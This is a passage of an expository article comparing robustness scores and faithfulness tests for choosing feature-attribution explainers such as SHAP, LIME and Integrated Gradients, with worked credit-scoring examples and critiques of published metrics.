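# Choosing an explanation method: one robustness score or several faithfulness tests

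## Explanation methods and why one has to be chosen

Explainable artificial intelligence is the part of machine learning that tries to explain the outputs of models too complex for people to understand by inspection, such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees. Its methods, called explainers, take a model and an input and return an explanation of the model's output. The most popular explainers return an attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. The number is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. Readers usually look first at the few features with the largest numbers.

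Credit is a common example, partly because lenders in the United States must by law send rejected applicants a notice of the "principal reasons". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe proposals to draw those reasons from explainers, now that some lenders use black-box models to decide. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, work through a case that a lender might well refuse. A 34-year-old tenant who earns $92,000 a year asks to borrow $92,000 for a venture, and the model puts the chance of default at 94 per cent. The attribution, which averages the scores of two explainers, gives the size of the loan +0.33, about three times the next largest score. Income gets −0.06, the venture purpose −0.07 and age −0.01, so all three counted slightly in the applicant's favour. From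 these scores, a loan officer can tell the applicant that the loan was too large.

### How explainers arrive at their numbers

To measure how much the size of the loan mattered, we need to know what the model would have returned for a loan of another size. Explainers that "remove" a feature therefore replace it with a reference value, called the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual choices: zero for every feature, the population average, a draw from the training data, or a baseline made for the specific case, such as a blurred copy of an image.

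The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. It needs no baseline, but it describes the model's behavior only very close to the input. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature between the two points. The attributions therefore add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

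Other explainers alter the input and measure how the output changes. Occlusion replaces one piece of the input at a time and records how far the output moves. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, describe the early version, in which a grey square slides across a picture. In a table of loan data, occlusion can overwrite one column with, for example, its mean. RISE covers a picture with many random soft masks, records the model's score for the class in question under each mask, and averages the masks with those scores as weights. A region gets a high attribution if the score tends to stay high when the region is visible. LIME removes random subsets of features and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to the altered inputs closest to the original. The model's coefficients are the attribution.

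SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which divides a payoff among players in cooperative game theory. It starts from the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each switch. It then averages each feature's changes over every possible order of switches. With six groups of features, this takes 64 runs of the model for each baseline. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses all 64 to compute the reasons for a credit refusal exactly. Each additional group doubles the number of runs, so the widely used Kernel SHAP samples combinations of features and estimates the values with a weighted linear regression.

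These methods can give different results, as a hypothetical lender's risk score illustrates. The score is the loan size, in tens of thousands of dollars, multiplied by the number of missed payments. An applicant who wants $30,000 and has missed one payment scores 3.

| Explainer | Baseline | Loan size | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | 1 | 3 |
| Occlusion | no loan, none missed | 3 | 3 |
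| SHAP or Integrated Gradients | no loan, none missed | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| SHAP or Integrated Gradients | $20,000, none missed | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| SHAP or Integrated Gradients | $10,000, one missed | 2 | 0 |

No row contains a mistake. The occlusion attributions add up to 6 points for a score of 3 because removing either feature removes the whole product. In the last row, the missed payment receives an attribution of zero because the applicant matches the baseline on that feature, even though the score would be zero without it. Schlegel and Hänsch report the same problem with images, where a region that has the baseline's colour can receive a low attribution however much it matters.

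*GRANITE* (2026) takes two sources of disagreement between explainers from earlier work. The first, present in the toy score, is that explainers divide up interactions between features differently. The second is correlation between features. If an explainer replaces an applicant's income but leaves the loan-to-income ratio unchanged, the model scores a person who could not exist. Some versions of SHAP allow such combinations, while others replace a feature only with values that fit the remaining features. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions coincide in general only when the features are independent, which features in a credit file rarely are.

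### The disagreement problem

Real models produce the same conflicts. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) applied four explainers to a single prediction of diabetes. The patient's body-mass index counted against the diagnosis under SHAP but in favour of it under Integrated Gradients. Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP and LIME over samples of loan applicants and found that eight features appeared in both top tens, but only one appeared in both top threes. Owning a home ranked first under LIME and eleventh under SHAP. A refusal notice has room for only a few reasons, so the order determines which ones the applicant reads. Averaging the two explainers, as Pratama and Tseng's own system did, does not resolve the disagreement. They concluded that the average of two rankings in different orders is "not the consensus of anything".

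Conflict between explanations of the same prediction is called the disagreement problem, after *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022). The study began with interviews of 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one explainer on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They counted two explanations as disagreeing if the top features, their order or their signs differed. One interviewee, for example, had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial under one explainer and against it under another. They did not count differences in the raw numbers, since LIME's coefficients and SHAP's values are on different scales.

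Krishna and colleagues turned those complaints into measures and applied them to six explainers on four datasets. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explainers have in common, and rank agreement also requires each feature to hold the same position in both lists. On a neural network trained to reproduce risk scores for criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. On news articles, where every word is a feature, rank agreement mostly fell below 0.1. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on photographs divided into large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But on single pixels, the correlation was 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages a gradient over noisy copies of the input.

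For practitioners, the most important part of the study is how people settled such conflicts. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants, about half of them from universities, pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. The most common reasons were the theory or publication date behind a method (33 per cent) and a match with the participant's own intuition (32 per cent). Asked about their daily work, 14 participants said that they ran into disagreement. Of these, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two proposed a measure such as fidelity. The paper's often-repeated figure of 86 per cent who chose arbitrarily or did not know how to choose therefore rests on 12 of 14 people, a group too small to give a good estimate for the profession.

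Later work suggests that the problem persists, though unevenly. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues, 2026) compared four explainers on models that learn from relational databases. Most of the explainers ranked the columns alike when the model predicted a quantity, but they agreed much less when it assigned a class, such as whether an applicant is a good or bad risk. The agreement on quantities calls for caution because two of the four explainers estimate the same Shapley value, so they ought to agree, and because the rankings describe a model's behaviour over many predictions, where conflicts about individual cases can cancel out. Schlegel and Hänsch found contradictions within a single family of explainers, those that hide patches of an image. On radar images of floods, changing the size or shape of the hidden patch,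 or what replaced it, was enough to produce contradictory maps.

People still seem to choose methods in much the same way, judging by a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners in *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026). Just over half picked their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 47 per cent because it was popular, and 29 per cent because it had rigorous research behind it. When asked about their difficulties, 44 per cent said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The sample is again small, and people who like explainers may have been more likely to respond. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 experts, only 4 of whom said their methods met their goals.

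### Why there is no answer key

Disagreement between explainers is more than a nuisance because, outside artificial test cases, nobody can check which one is right. Checking would require already knowing what the model relied on, which is what a lender uses an explainer to find out.

Developers can inspect every weight of a model, but that does not give them a key to the correct attribution. The invented lender's formula is fully known too, and the table still holds five attributions, because there is no agreed way to compress a formula into one number per feature. Sarpong and Commey say the question of which attribution is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which mathematical properties one wants an attribution to have. That seems right for two explainers that each do what they promise, but it does not excuse an explainer that gives a large number to a feature the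 model ignores.

Researchers have tried several substitutes for a known correct explanation. One is to explain a linear model and treat its coefficients as the truth. Rawal and colleagues object that this gives every applicant the same correct explanation, when the point of explaining a single decision is that applicants differ. Another is to have people mark the part of an image that ought to matter, but this rewards an explainer for highlighting that part even if the model used other parts. A third is agreement among explainers, which *XALIGN* (2026) treats as a practical indicator that helps users trust what they see. But in the table above, SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree to the decimal under each of the three baselines, so their agreement doesn't help choose the baseline.

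### What to judge explainers by

Without an answer key, people judge explainers by measurable properties. Robustness means that similar inputs receive similar explanations, and astuteness measures it as a single probability. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for the input explained. It has many tests, most of which alter the input and observe the output. Usefulness is whether people, or an audit, do a defined task better with the explanation than without it, and measuring it usually requires a study with human users. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, give the practical reason for wanting robustness and faithfulness. Users assume that an explanation also holds for cases they see as similar, and they draw wrong conclusions if it misstates how the model decided.

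Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns against this and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. For example, Pratama and Tseng gave the attributions for their 94 per cent applicant to a small language model and had it write the rationale. The text was fluent and got the level of risk right. But it gave the applicant's age, income and venture plans as reasons for the risk, although the attributions had scored all three as lowering it, and it never mentioned the size of the loan. A casual reader would have missed these errors, though this is only one audited case and Pratama and Tseng claim no failure rate from it. Even a text that passes such an audit has only been shown to match the attributions, so it will misdescribe the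 model if SHAP does.

Many people nevertheless use plausibility to choose between competing explanations. Participants in the study by Krishna and colleagues relied on it when they went with their intuition, and in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues the most common check, at 44 per cent, was comparison with expert knowledge. This check fails when an explanation is most needed. If a credit model has learned to rely on something absurd or illegal, an expert will find a reassuring but unfaithful explanation more plausible than the faithful one.

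A practitioner with several explainers and one model therefore has to decide what to measure. They can compute a single robustness score and choose the best-scoring explainer, or run several faithfulness tests on each explainer and consider the results together. Few authors recommend either approach without qualification. Moshkovitz and colleagues regard faithfulness as necessary in most cases but never sufficient, and they include robustness among the other properties that some uses require. For Subhash and colleagues, the requirements depend on the reader. A refused applicant needs a short list of changes with no false entries, because acting on a false one achieves nothing. A scientist studying a model of protein interactions can weed out false leads, and so would rather have a long list than miss a real one.

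## The case for one robustness score

A practitioner can measure robustness with a model, an explainer and pairs of similar inputs, without knowing the correct explanation or recruiting users. If the result is a single number between 0 and 1, the practitioner can rank explainers by it and choose the one that scores best.

Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, make the case with an example of two patients who have identical symptoms and similar demographics, and who receive the same diagnosis from a model. A clinician would expect the model to have relied on similar factors for both. If the explainer attributes the diagnosis to blood pressure for one patient and age for the other, the clinician has reason to distrust the explanations, even without knowing which factor the model used.

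Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, give two arguments for expecting similar inputs to have similar explanations. First, an explanation that is valid around an input should stay roughly the same nearby, or it describes only a single point. Second, people use explanations to predict what the model will do with slightly different inputs, such as a request for $1,000 less, and they can do this only if the explanation is stable. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, add that unstable explanations could be easier for an attacker to manipulate.

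Popular explainers are often not robust. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for a tiny alteration to a photograph of a bull mastiff that would change its gradient map as much as possible. The altered photograph looked almost the same, and the model's probability for the breed went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the two maps differed strikingly. A worst-case search is weak evidence about ordinary variation, but on handwritten digits, random noise was enough to change the explanations from LIME and occlusion dramatically while the predicted probability barely moved.

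### Scores for a single input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's own score, the local Lipschitz estimate, measures how much an explanation changes relative to the change in the input. For two nearby inputs, it divides the distance between their lists of attributions by the distance between the inputs. The estimate for an input is the largest such ratio among its neighbours.

The hypothetical lender's risk score is the loan size, in tens of thousands of dollars, times the number of missed payments. One applicant wants $30,000 and another wants $32,000, and each has missed one payment, so their inputs are 0.2 apart. With a baseline of no loan and no missed payments, SHAP gives the first applicant 1.5 and 1.5, and the second 1.6 and 1.6. Those lists are 0.14 apart, so the ratio is 0.71.

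Two papers can use the same name for scores that measure different things. Average sensitivity is the mean ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input, while the local Lipschitz estimate is the largest such ratio. *DocXEval* (2026), however, uses "average sensitivity" for the mean distance between explanations, without dividing by the change in the input. Maximum sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, is the largest distance between explanations for perturbations within a set radius, also without dividing. *FRInGe* (2026) reports a "max sensitivity" that first scales every list of attributions to the same length and then divides by the size of the perturbation, which makes it closer to a local Lipschitz estimate.

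Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, proposed relative input stability because explainers produce numbers of very different sizes. This measure uses the percentage change in each attribution and each feature, and compares only inputs that the model puts in the same class. Despite the name, a high value means an unstable explanation. Percentages can also exaggerate small changes. An attribution that goes from 0.001 to 0.01 has changed by 900 per cent, but few readers would consider that change important.

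Agarwal and colleagues also object that the model may behave differently on two similar inputs, in which case the explanations should differ too. *There is More to Attention* (2025) makes the same point about the local Lipschitz estimate, which penalises a correct explanation of an unstable model, and *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) repeats a warning that such metrics can unfairly penalise changes in attributions. Agarwal and colleagues dealt with their objection by adding two versions, one that divides by the change in the model's hidden layers and one that divides by the change in its output. None of the explainers they tested was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on the two added versions, which is not surprising, since Sarpong and Commey note that raw gradients are unstable in practice and that this was one of the main reasons for inventing SmoothGrad.

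A robustness score based on the worst neighbour found also depends on how extensive the search is. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 evaluations of each explainer per input, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slow. *FRInGe* uses ten random perturbations and describes the result as an approximation to the worst case. A longer search can only raise the score, so a fair comparison requires the same search effort for every explainer.

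None of these scores has an upper limit, and each describes only one input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is ideal and use their score only to compare explainers. These scores alone don't give a practitioner one number for an explainer over a whole dataset.

### Astuteness

Astuteness turns the same ratio into a probability. Khan and colleagues took the name from earlier work on classifiers, where it is the probability that two nearby inputs receive the same label. Two lists of attributions are seldom identical, so for explainers they ask whether the lists are close enough. In symbols, astuteness is

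P( ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ λ · ‖x − x′‖, given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r ).

Here x and x′ are two inputs drawn at random from the data, φ(x) and φ(x′) are their attributions, and the double bars stand for distance. The radius r sets how close two inputs must be to count as neighbours. The multiplier λ sets how far apart their attributions may be, relative to the distance between the inputs.

One estimates astuteness by computing the ratio for pairs of data points no more than r apart, then finding the share of ratios no larger than λ. The pair of applicants above, with a ratio of 0.71, counts as a success at λ = 1 and a failure at λ = 0.5. Calculating this share for many values of λ gives a curve that rises towards 1, and the area under the curve summarises it.

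This procedure has two advantages over the scores for single inputs. It covers the whole dataset, so one unusual input cannot dominate the result. It also uses real data points, whereas adding noise to an applicant's file can describe a person who could not exist.

The choice of r weakens the second advantage. Khan and colleagues set r to the median distance between pairs of training points, which they call standard practice and which leaves enough pairs to count. But half of all pairs lie within the median by definition, so in a lender's records half of all pairs of applicants would count as near, including many whom no loan officer would call alike and some whom the model treated differently. The argument about two near-identical patients supports a much smaller r, but in data with many features, a small r may leave hardly any pairs to count.

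Scale is a more serious problem. If an explainer multiplies all its attributions by ten, every ratio grows tenfold and astuteness at a given λ can fall, although the explanations still rank the features in the same order and give each the same share. The lender's formula shows this without artificial rescaling. With a baseline of no loan and no missed payments, occlusion always gives exactly twice SHAP's attributions. The ratio for the two applicants is therefore 1.41 under occlusion, so the pair fails at λ = 1, although it passes under SHAP. SHAP looks more robust only because it splits the interaction between the features in half. Subhash and colleagues raise the same difficulty for maximum sensitivity and Lipschitz-type stability scores, which are hard to compare across explainers because explainers differ in range and magnitude.

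### Why smoother models have more stable explanations

Khan and colleagues' main theorems link an explainer's astuteness to the smoothness of the model. A model is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs, so a small L means a smooth model. Neural networks rarely satisfy this everywhere for a useful L, so the theorems require it only for most nearby pairs of inputs. Pairs within r of each other must satisfy the condition with probability at least 1 − α.

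Under the theorem, SHAP's astuteness is then at least 1 − β when λ = 2 · d^(1/p) · L, where d is the number of features and p sets the type of distance. All the experiments use p = 2, ordinary straight-line distance, so λ = 2√d · L. The probability β is at least α and approaches α under certain conditions on the data.

The proof uses the fact that a SHAP attribution is a weighted average of differences between two outputs, one with the feature present and one with it masked. Setting the same features to zero in two neighbouring inputs cannot move the inputs further apart, so each output changes by at most L times the original distance between them. The difference between the outputs therefore changes by at most 2L times that distance, and so does the attribution. Measured in the p-norm, the full vector of d attributions changes by at most 2L · d^(1/p) times the distance.

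The assumption that most needs evidence is that a model that is smooth on real applicants is also smooth on applicants with some features blanked out. SHAP runs the model mainly on these masked inputs, while α describes real ones. Khan and colleagues assume that the data distribution covers masked inputs too, and β approaches α if exact zeros are very rare in the data. But their supporting lemma in effect assumes that smoothness carries over to masked inputs, because it counts a masked input as a violation exactly when the unmasked original is one.

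CXPlain, like occlusion, scores a feature by the effect of removing it alone, and both have the same λ as SHAP. The proof of the theorem for these explainers assumes that the change between the unmasked inputs is larger than the change between the masked ones. Nothing guarantees this, although Khan and colleagues say the theorem needs no extra assumption. The λ for RISE is half as large because RISE averages outputs rather than differences between outputs. The RISE theorem covers only models that satisfy the condition for every neighbouring pair.

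The theorems give loose predictions. Handwritten digits in the standard MNIST collection have 784 pixels, which makes λ for SHAP equal to 56L. Khan and colleagues compared the area under the predicted curve with the area they observed. For SHAP on one simulated dataset, the predicted area was 0.184 and the observed area was 0.945 when the model was a support vector machine. When the model was linear, the predicted area was 0.950 and the observed area was 0.994. The observed area was never below the prediction, as it should be, but a developer could not have learned from the theorem how astute SHAP would be. Khan and colleagues accept that the bound could be tighter.

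They also tested whether smoothing a model improves its explanations. They trained three versions of the same four-layer network, with no constraint on L, a mild one and a strong one, and measured the astuteness of SHAP, RISE and CXPlain on each. All three explainers reached an astuteness of 1 at a smaller λ on the most constrained network. On MNIST, the mild constraint lowered test accuracy only slightly, from 97.6 to 96.9 per cent, while the strong one lowered it to 80.9 per cent. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, accuracy was 49.7 per cent with no constraint, 49.1 with the mild one and 32.8 with the strong one.

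The experiment gives developers something they can act on, which few evaluation methods do, but its interpretation is less certain. Constraining L also tends to make the model's outputs vary less, which shrinks the attributions. Smaller attributions raise astuteness at a given λ even if the pattern of explanation stays the same, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from smoother explanations rather than smaller attributions.

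### Ranking explainers by astuteness

Khan and colleagues conclude from their curves that CXPlain is the most robust of the three explainers and RISE the least. Their table of areas supports only the part about RISE, which comes last in 24 of the 27 combinations of dataset and model. SHAP beats CXPlain in 18, loses in 7 and ties in 2, and the difference is usually less than 0.05. Based on those numbers, a practitioner would choose SHAP or decide that the difference was too small to matter.

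A second comparison used four datasets and ready-made models from OpenXAI, a public benchmark for explainers. On neural networks, LIME scored higher on astuteness than SHAP for all four datasets, with an area of 0.506 against 0.130 on home-equity loans. On logistic regression, SHAP scored higher for three of the four. The better explainer depends on the model, so a practitioner cannot choose one from someone else's results.

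These comparisons also mix stability with scale, because LIME's coefficients and SHAP's values are in different units. Khan and colleagues provide a partial check by reporting relative input stability alongside astuteness and PGI, a faithfulness test. They say that astuteness and relative input stability generally favour the same explainer, but in their table the two agree in five of the eight comparisons, little better than chance.

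### Normalised astuteness

Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Lipschitzness and the Stable Rank for Comparing Explanation Models*, accept astuteness but object that somebody has to pick λ, and that a different λ gives a different measure of robustness. They propose that a robustness metric should be bounded, so that a best and a worst value exist; depend only on the explainer under test; give one number for all the data points together; and have as few settings as possible, ideally just r.

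The local Lipschitz estimate and average sensitivity are unbounded and don't give a single number. An earlier remedy divides the best explainer's score by each explainer's score, but then an explainer's result can change when another explainer is added to the comparison. Raw astuteness fails because it depends on λ. Simpson and colleagues' checklist also marks it as unbounded, but it is a probability and therefore bounded, as their text says.

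Their alternative, normalised astuteness, takes three steps:

1. For each explainer, increase λ until astuteness reaches 1.
2. Divide the λ axis by that final value, so that every explainer's curve reaches 1 at the right-hand end.
3. Take the area under the rescaled curve.

They applied it to neural networks of four depths on three small problems, XOR, Iris and MNIST. XOR is a toy problem in which the class depends on whether exactly one of two features is positive. Iris contains flower measurements, and MNIST contains images of handwritten digits.

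| Dataset | Explainer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | SHAP | 0.782 | 0.849 | 0.748 | 0.836 |
| XOR | LIME | 0.890 | 0.903 | 0.875 | 0.908 |
| XOR | Integrated Gradients | 0.761 | 0.797 | 0.627 | 0.766 |
| Iris | SHAP | 0.967 | 0.968 | 0.990 | 0.978 |
| Iris | LIME | 0.937 | 0.903 | 0.987 | 0.971 |
| Iris | Integrated Gradients | 0.786 | 0.940 | 0.836 | 0.862 |
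| MNIST | SHAP | 0.950 | 0.951 | 0.952 | 0.968 |
| MNIST | LIME | 0.677 | 0.675 | 0.754 | 0.745 |
| MNIST | Integrated Gradients | 0.717 | 0.677 | 0.698 | 0.704 |

LIME ranks first on XOR and SHAP ranks first on the other two problems, at every network depth. Integrated Gradients comes last in nine of the twelve comparisons. Simpson and colleagues suspect that its choice of baseline matters and leave the question to later work.

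The paper's figures for XOR are inconsistent. For a two-layer network, the text gives 0.9895 for SHAP and 0.7943 for Integrated Gradients. One table gives 0.7819 and 0.6969, and the table above gives 0.7819 and 0.7614. A third table reverses the ranking, with 0.6248 for SHAP and 0.7614 for Integrated Gradients. Separate training runs could explain this, but then the score varies between runs by more than many of the gaps in the table above, and the tables give no error margins. For SHAP on the same problem, the paper also reports a mean local Lipschitz estimate of 0.0414 and a mean average sensitivity of 0.7564. The first measure takes the largest of a set of ratios and the second takes their mean, over the same neighbourhoods. The first therefore cannot be smaller than the second, so at least one figure is wrong.

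Even with perfect figures, the score would measure only how small the mean ratio is relative to the largest, which is not what it seems to measure. The astuteness curve gives the share of pairs whose ratio is at or below each λ and reaches 1 at the largest ratio, so the area under the rescaled curve equals 1 minus the quotient of the mean and largest ratios. Multiplying every attribution by ten changes neither the quotient nor the score, which solves the scale problem. SHAP and occlusion now tie on the lender's formula, as they should.

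But the largest ratio is in the denominator, so one very bad pair improves the score. Suppose that 100 neighbouring pairs have a mean ratio of 1 and a largest ratio of 2. The score is 0.5. Now suppose that one pair with a ratio of 1 changes, so that its explanations are 100 times as far apart as its inputs. The mean rises to 1.99, the largest ratio to 100, and the score to 0.98. The explainer now gives very different reasons to two patients who should have received the same ones, yet a practitioner who ranked by this score would prefer it. A larger sample is more likely to contain such a pair, so the score can rise as data are added.

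Simpson and colleagues say that a score of 1 indicates perfect robustness. But an explainer that returns the same attribution for every input has no score, because all its ratios are zero and the second step divides by zero. An explainer whose ratio is nonzero and the same for every pair scores 0. For example, SHAP scores 0 on a linear model that gives every feature the same weight, although few explanations could vary more smoothly. A high score means that most pairs do much better than the worst pair, but those pairs may still do poorly.

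Normalising also means that the theorems no longer apply to the score, because they limit λ and the second step discards the size of λ. If a developer multiplies a model's output by ten, L and the guaranteed λ both grow tenfold, but normalised astuteness does not change. A smooth model therefore need not score highly.

### Bounds that weaken as data grow

Simpson and colleagues also derived astuteness bounds for explainers that Khan and colleagues had left out. For SmoothGrad, λ is 2L divided by the smallest distance between any two points. For Integrated Gradients, it is 3√d · L times the largest distance divided by the smallest. For LIME, it is L plus a constant divided by the smallest distance, and the constant grows with the number of data points.

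λ depends on the smallest distance between inputs because L limits how steep the model is, but not how suddenly the steepness changes. SmoothGrad averages gradients, each of length at most L, so two of its explanations can differ by up to 2L however close the inputs are. Expressing that difference as a multiple of the distance between inputs requires dividing 2L by the smallest distance that occurs. If the two closest applicants are 0.01 apart, λ is 200L. If a larger file contains two who are 0.001 apart, λ is 2,000L, which almost any explainer would satisfy. Over a continuous region, points can be arbitrarily close, so the proof gives no finite λ.

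SHAP, RISE and CXPlain avoid this problem because they compare outputs, and L does limit how much those change. Simpson and colleagues cite earlier work that handles Integrated Gradients by assuming that the gradient also changes smoothly, which is a stronger assumption about the model. Their LIME proof has another gap because it bounds the difference between the fitted linear model's outputs at two points, while LIME users read its coefficients.

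### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

Other robustness measures give very different results for SHAP. In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) compared it with LIME and DeepLIFT, which passes the difference between an output and a reference output back through the layers of a neural network. They altered each test input slightly, kept the altered versions that received the same prediction, and calculated the rank correlation between the original attributions and the new ones. Across five datasets, the average correlations were 0.79 to 0.98 for DeepLIFT, 0.18 to 0.56 for LIME, and 0.09 to 0.36 for SHAP. They called LIME and SHAP unstable and left both out of their combined explanation.

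This does not contradict SHAP's high astuteness, because the two scores measure different changes. If ten features have attributions close to zero, a small alteration can reorder them and greatly lower the rank correlation while barely changing the attributions themselves. Neither score is ideal for a refusal notice with room for four reasons. Astuteness can miss a swap between the fourth and fifth reasons, while a rank correlation over all features also counts reorderings that no applicant will see.

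Sampling may also explain some of the gap. Khan and colleagues used a gradient-based approximation of SHAP for their neural networks, while Vascotto and colleagues used a version that works on any model. Such versions usually rely on random samples, so two runs on the same input can differ. Repeating SHAP on unchanged inputs would show how much of its instability comes from sampling. The theorem does not cover this variation because it concerns exact Shapley values, and Khan and colleagues describe both DeepLIFT and Kernel SHAP as approximations of SHAP.

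Robustness scores can also conflict within a single experiment. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared the explainers LIME, SHAP and LPI on logistic regression and naive Bayes models. SHAP was the most robust by the local Lipschitz measure, while LPI was the most robust by two measures based on the five most important features. A practitioner who wants a single score must still decide which changes in an explanation matter, and that depends on who will read the explanation.

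*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) defines an Explanation Reliability Index as 1/(1 + drift), where drift is the average distance an explanation moves under a small change. The change may be noise in the input, a redundant feature (such as temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit), a retrained model, a shift in the data or the next step in a time series. Each type of change gives a separate score, and users may combine the scores into one. The index covers practical problems that astuteness does not, such as explanations that change after a routine model update.

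The index has the same scale problem unless the chosen distance ignores the size of attributions. A drift of 0.1 gives a score of 0.91, but the same explainer in units ten times smaller has a drift of 1 and a score of 0.5. The results also need careful reading because the consistently high scorers include mutual information and a related measure of statistical dependence. The paper includes both as reference baselines because they describe a whole dataset and do not explain individual predictions. They are therefore unlikely to change much from one input to the next.

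Ranking explanation methods by one of these scores alone gives it more weight than its inventors do. Sengupta and colleagues present their index as a complement to faithfulness, and *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) lists low sensitivity, high faithfulness and low complexity as desirable properties. Yeh and colleagues observe that the least sensitive explanation is a constant one, which is useless. Khan and colleagues write that robustness varies in value by application, can conflict with correctness, and is "best viewed as one part of explanation reliability and trustworthiness".

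## The case for several faithfulness tests

Faithfulness tests check an explanation against the model, whereas robustness scores only compare explanations with one another and so cannot detect one that is stable but false. For example, if an attribution gives loan size the largest number, anyone who can run the model can check whether changing the loan size moves the output more than changing any other feature, as it should.

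One test is not enough, because a single attribution implies several things about the model. The applicant with a 94 per cent chance of default received +0.33 for the size of the loan and −0.06 for income. This implies that the loan size mattered more than income, and that it raised the risk while income lowered it. If the explainer's attributions add up to the output, they also imply by how much. An explainer can get the order right but the signs wrong, or get both right but the amounts wrong, and most common tests miss at least one of these errors.

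### Predicted and actual changes

Infidelity tests the amounts. The tester changes the input, works out from the attributions how far the output should move, and squares the gap between that prediction and the model's actual change. Yeh and colleagues, who introduced the measure, average this over many perturbations I:

E[ ( I · φ(x) − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

Here f is the model and φ(x) is the list of attributions. The term I · φ(x) multiplies each feature's change by its attribution and adds up the results. That suits gradients, which are rates of change. SHAP and occlusion attributions already include the size of the change, so they predict the change in the model's output by summing the attributions of the removed features. A score of zero means the explanation predicted every change in output exactly.

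The hypothetical lender's formula shows how much infidelity depends on the choice of perturbations. The applicant who wants $30,000 and has missed one payment scores 3. With a baseline of no loan and no missed payments, removing either feature or both lowers the score by 3, to zero. Occlusion's attributions of 3 and 3 predict a change of 3 for each single removal and 6 for the double one, while SHAP's 1.5 and 1.5 predict 1.5 and 3. Infidelity is therefore 0 for occlusion and 2.25 for SHAP if a tester removes one feature at a time, but 9 for occlusion and 0 for SHAP if the tester removes both together. If the three removals count equally, occlusion gets 3 and SHAP gets 1.5. The best possible attribution is then 2 and 2, which neither method returns.

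Yeh and colleagues prove the general version of this. Occlusion minimises infidelity when the perturbations remove one feature at a time, the gradient does so when they change one feature by a tiny amount, and Shapley values do so when they remove random sets of features with a particular weighting. The choice of perturbations therefore largely determines which method scores best. They see this as an advantage, because a user can specify the changes that matter and derive the explanation that best predicts their effects. A low infidelity is informative only if the reader cares about the changes used to measure it.

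Faithfulness correlation drops the amounts and keeps the proportions. The tester replaces many random sets of features with the baseline, always the same number at a time, and correlates two quantities across the sets S:

corr( sum of φ(x) over the features in S, f(x) − f(x with S at the baseline) )

A score of 1 means that the output always falls in proportion to the total attribution of the removed features. Because correlation ignores units, the tester can compare LIME with SHAP, which is difficult with infidelity. For the same reason, an explainer that exaggerates every attribution tenfold gets the same score. Adding the same amount to every attribution also leaves the score unchanged, since all the removed sets are the same size. The attributions +2, −1, −1 and +4, +1, +1 therefore get identical scores, yet an applicant given the second list would think that two features in their favour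 had counted against them.

The measure also requires both quantities to vary, which Shanklin and colleagues make a condition of the definition. On the lender's formula, each single removal changes the score by 3, so the correlation can't be calculated. With many features, the tester has to sample from the possible sets, since twenty features contain 15,504 different sets of five. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, which gives the definition above, warns that a sample may not yield an accurate estimate.

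A catalogue of metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, groups both measures with completeness checks, which compare the sum of all attributions with the difference between the model's outputs for the input and for the baseline. Occlusion fails such a check on the lender's formula. But Sarpong and Commey point out that some explainers pass by construction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients do, so a pass is no evidence that they divided the total correctly.

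### Removing the features that an explanation names

Many explanations reach the reader as a short list without numbers, such as the reasons in a refusal notice or the highlighted words in a document. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, built a benchmark for such lists from seven collections of text in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. They measure faithfulness with comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Let m(x) be the model's confidence in its prediction for the full text, and r the words that the explanation names:

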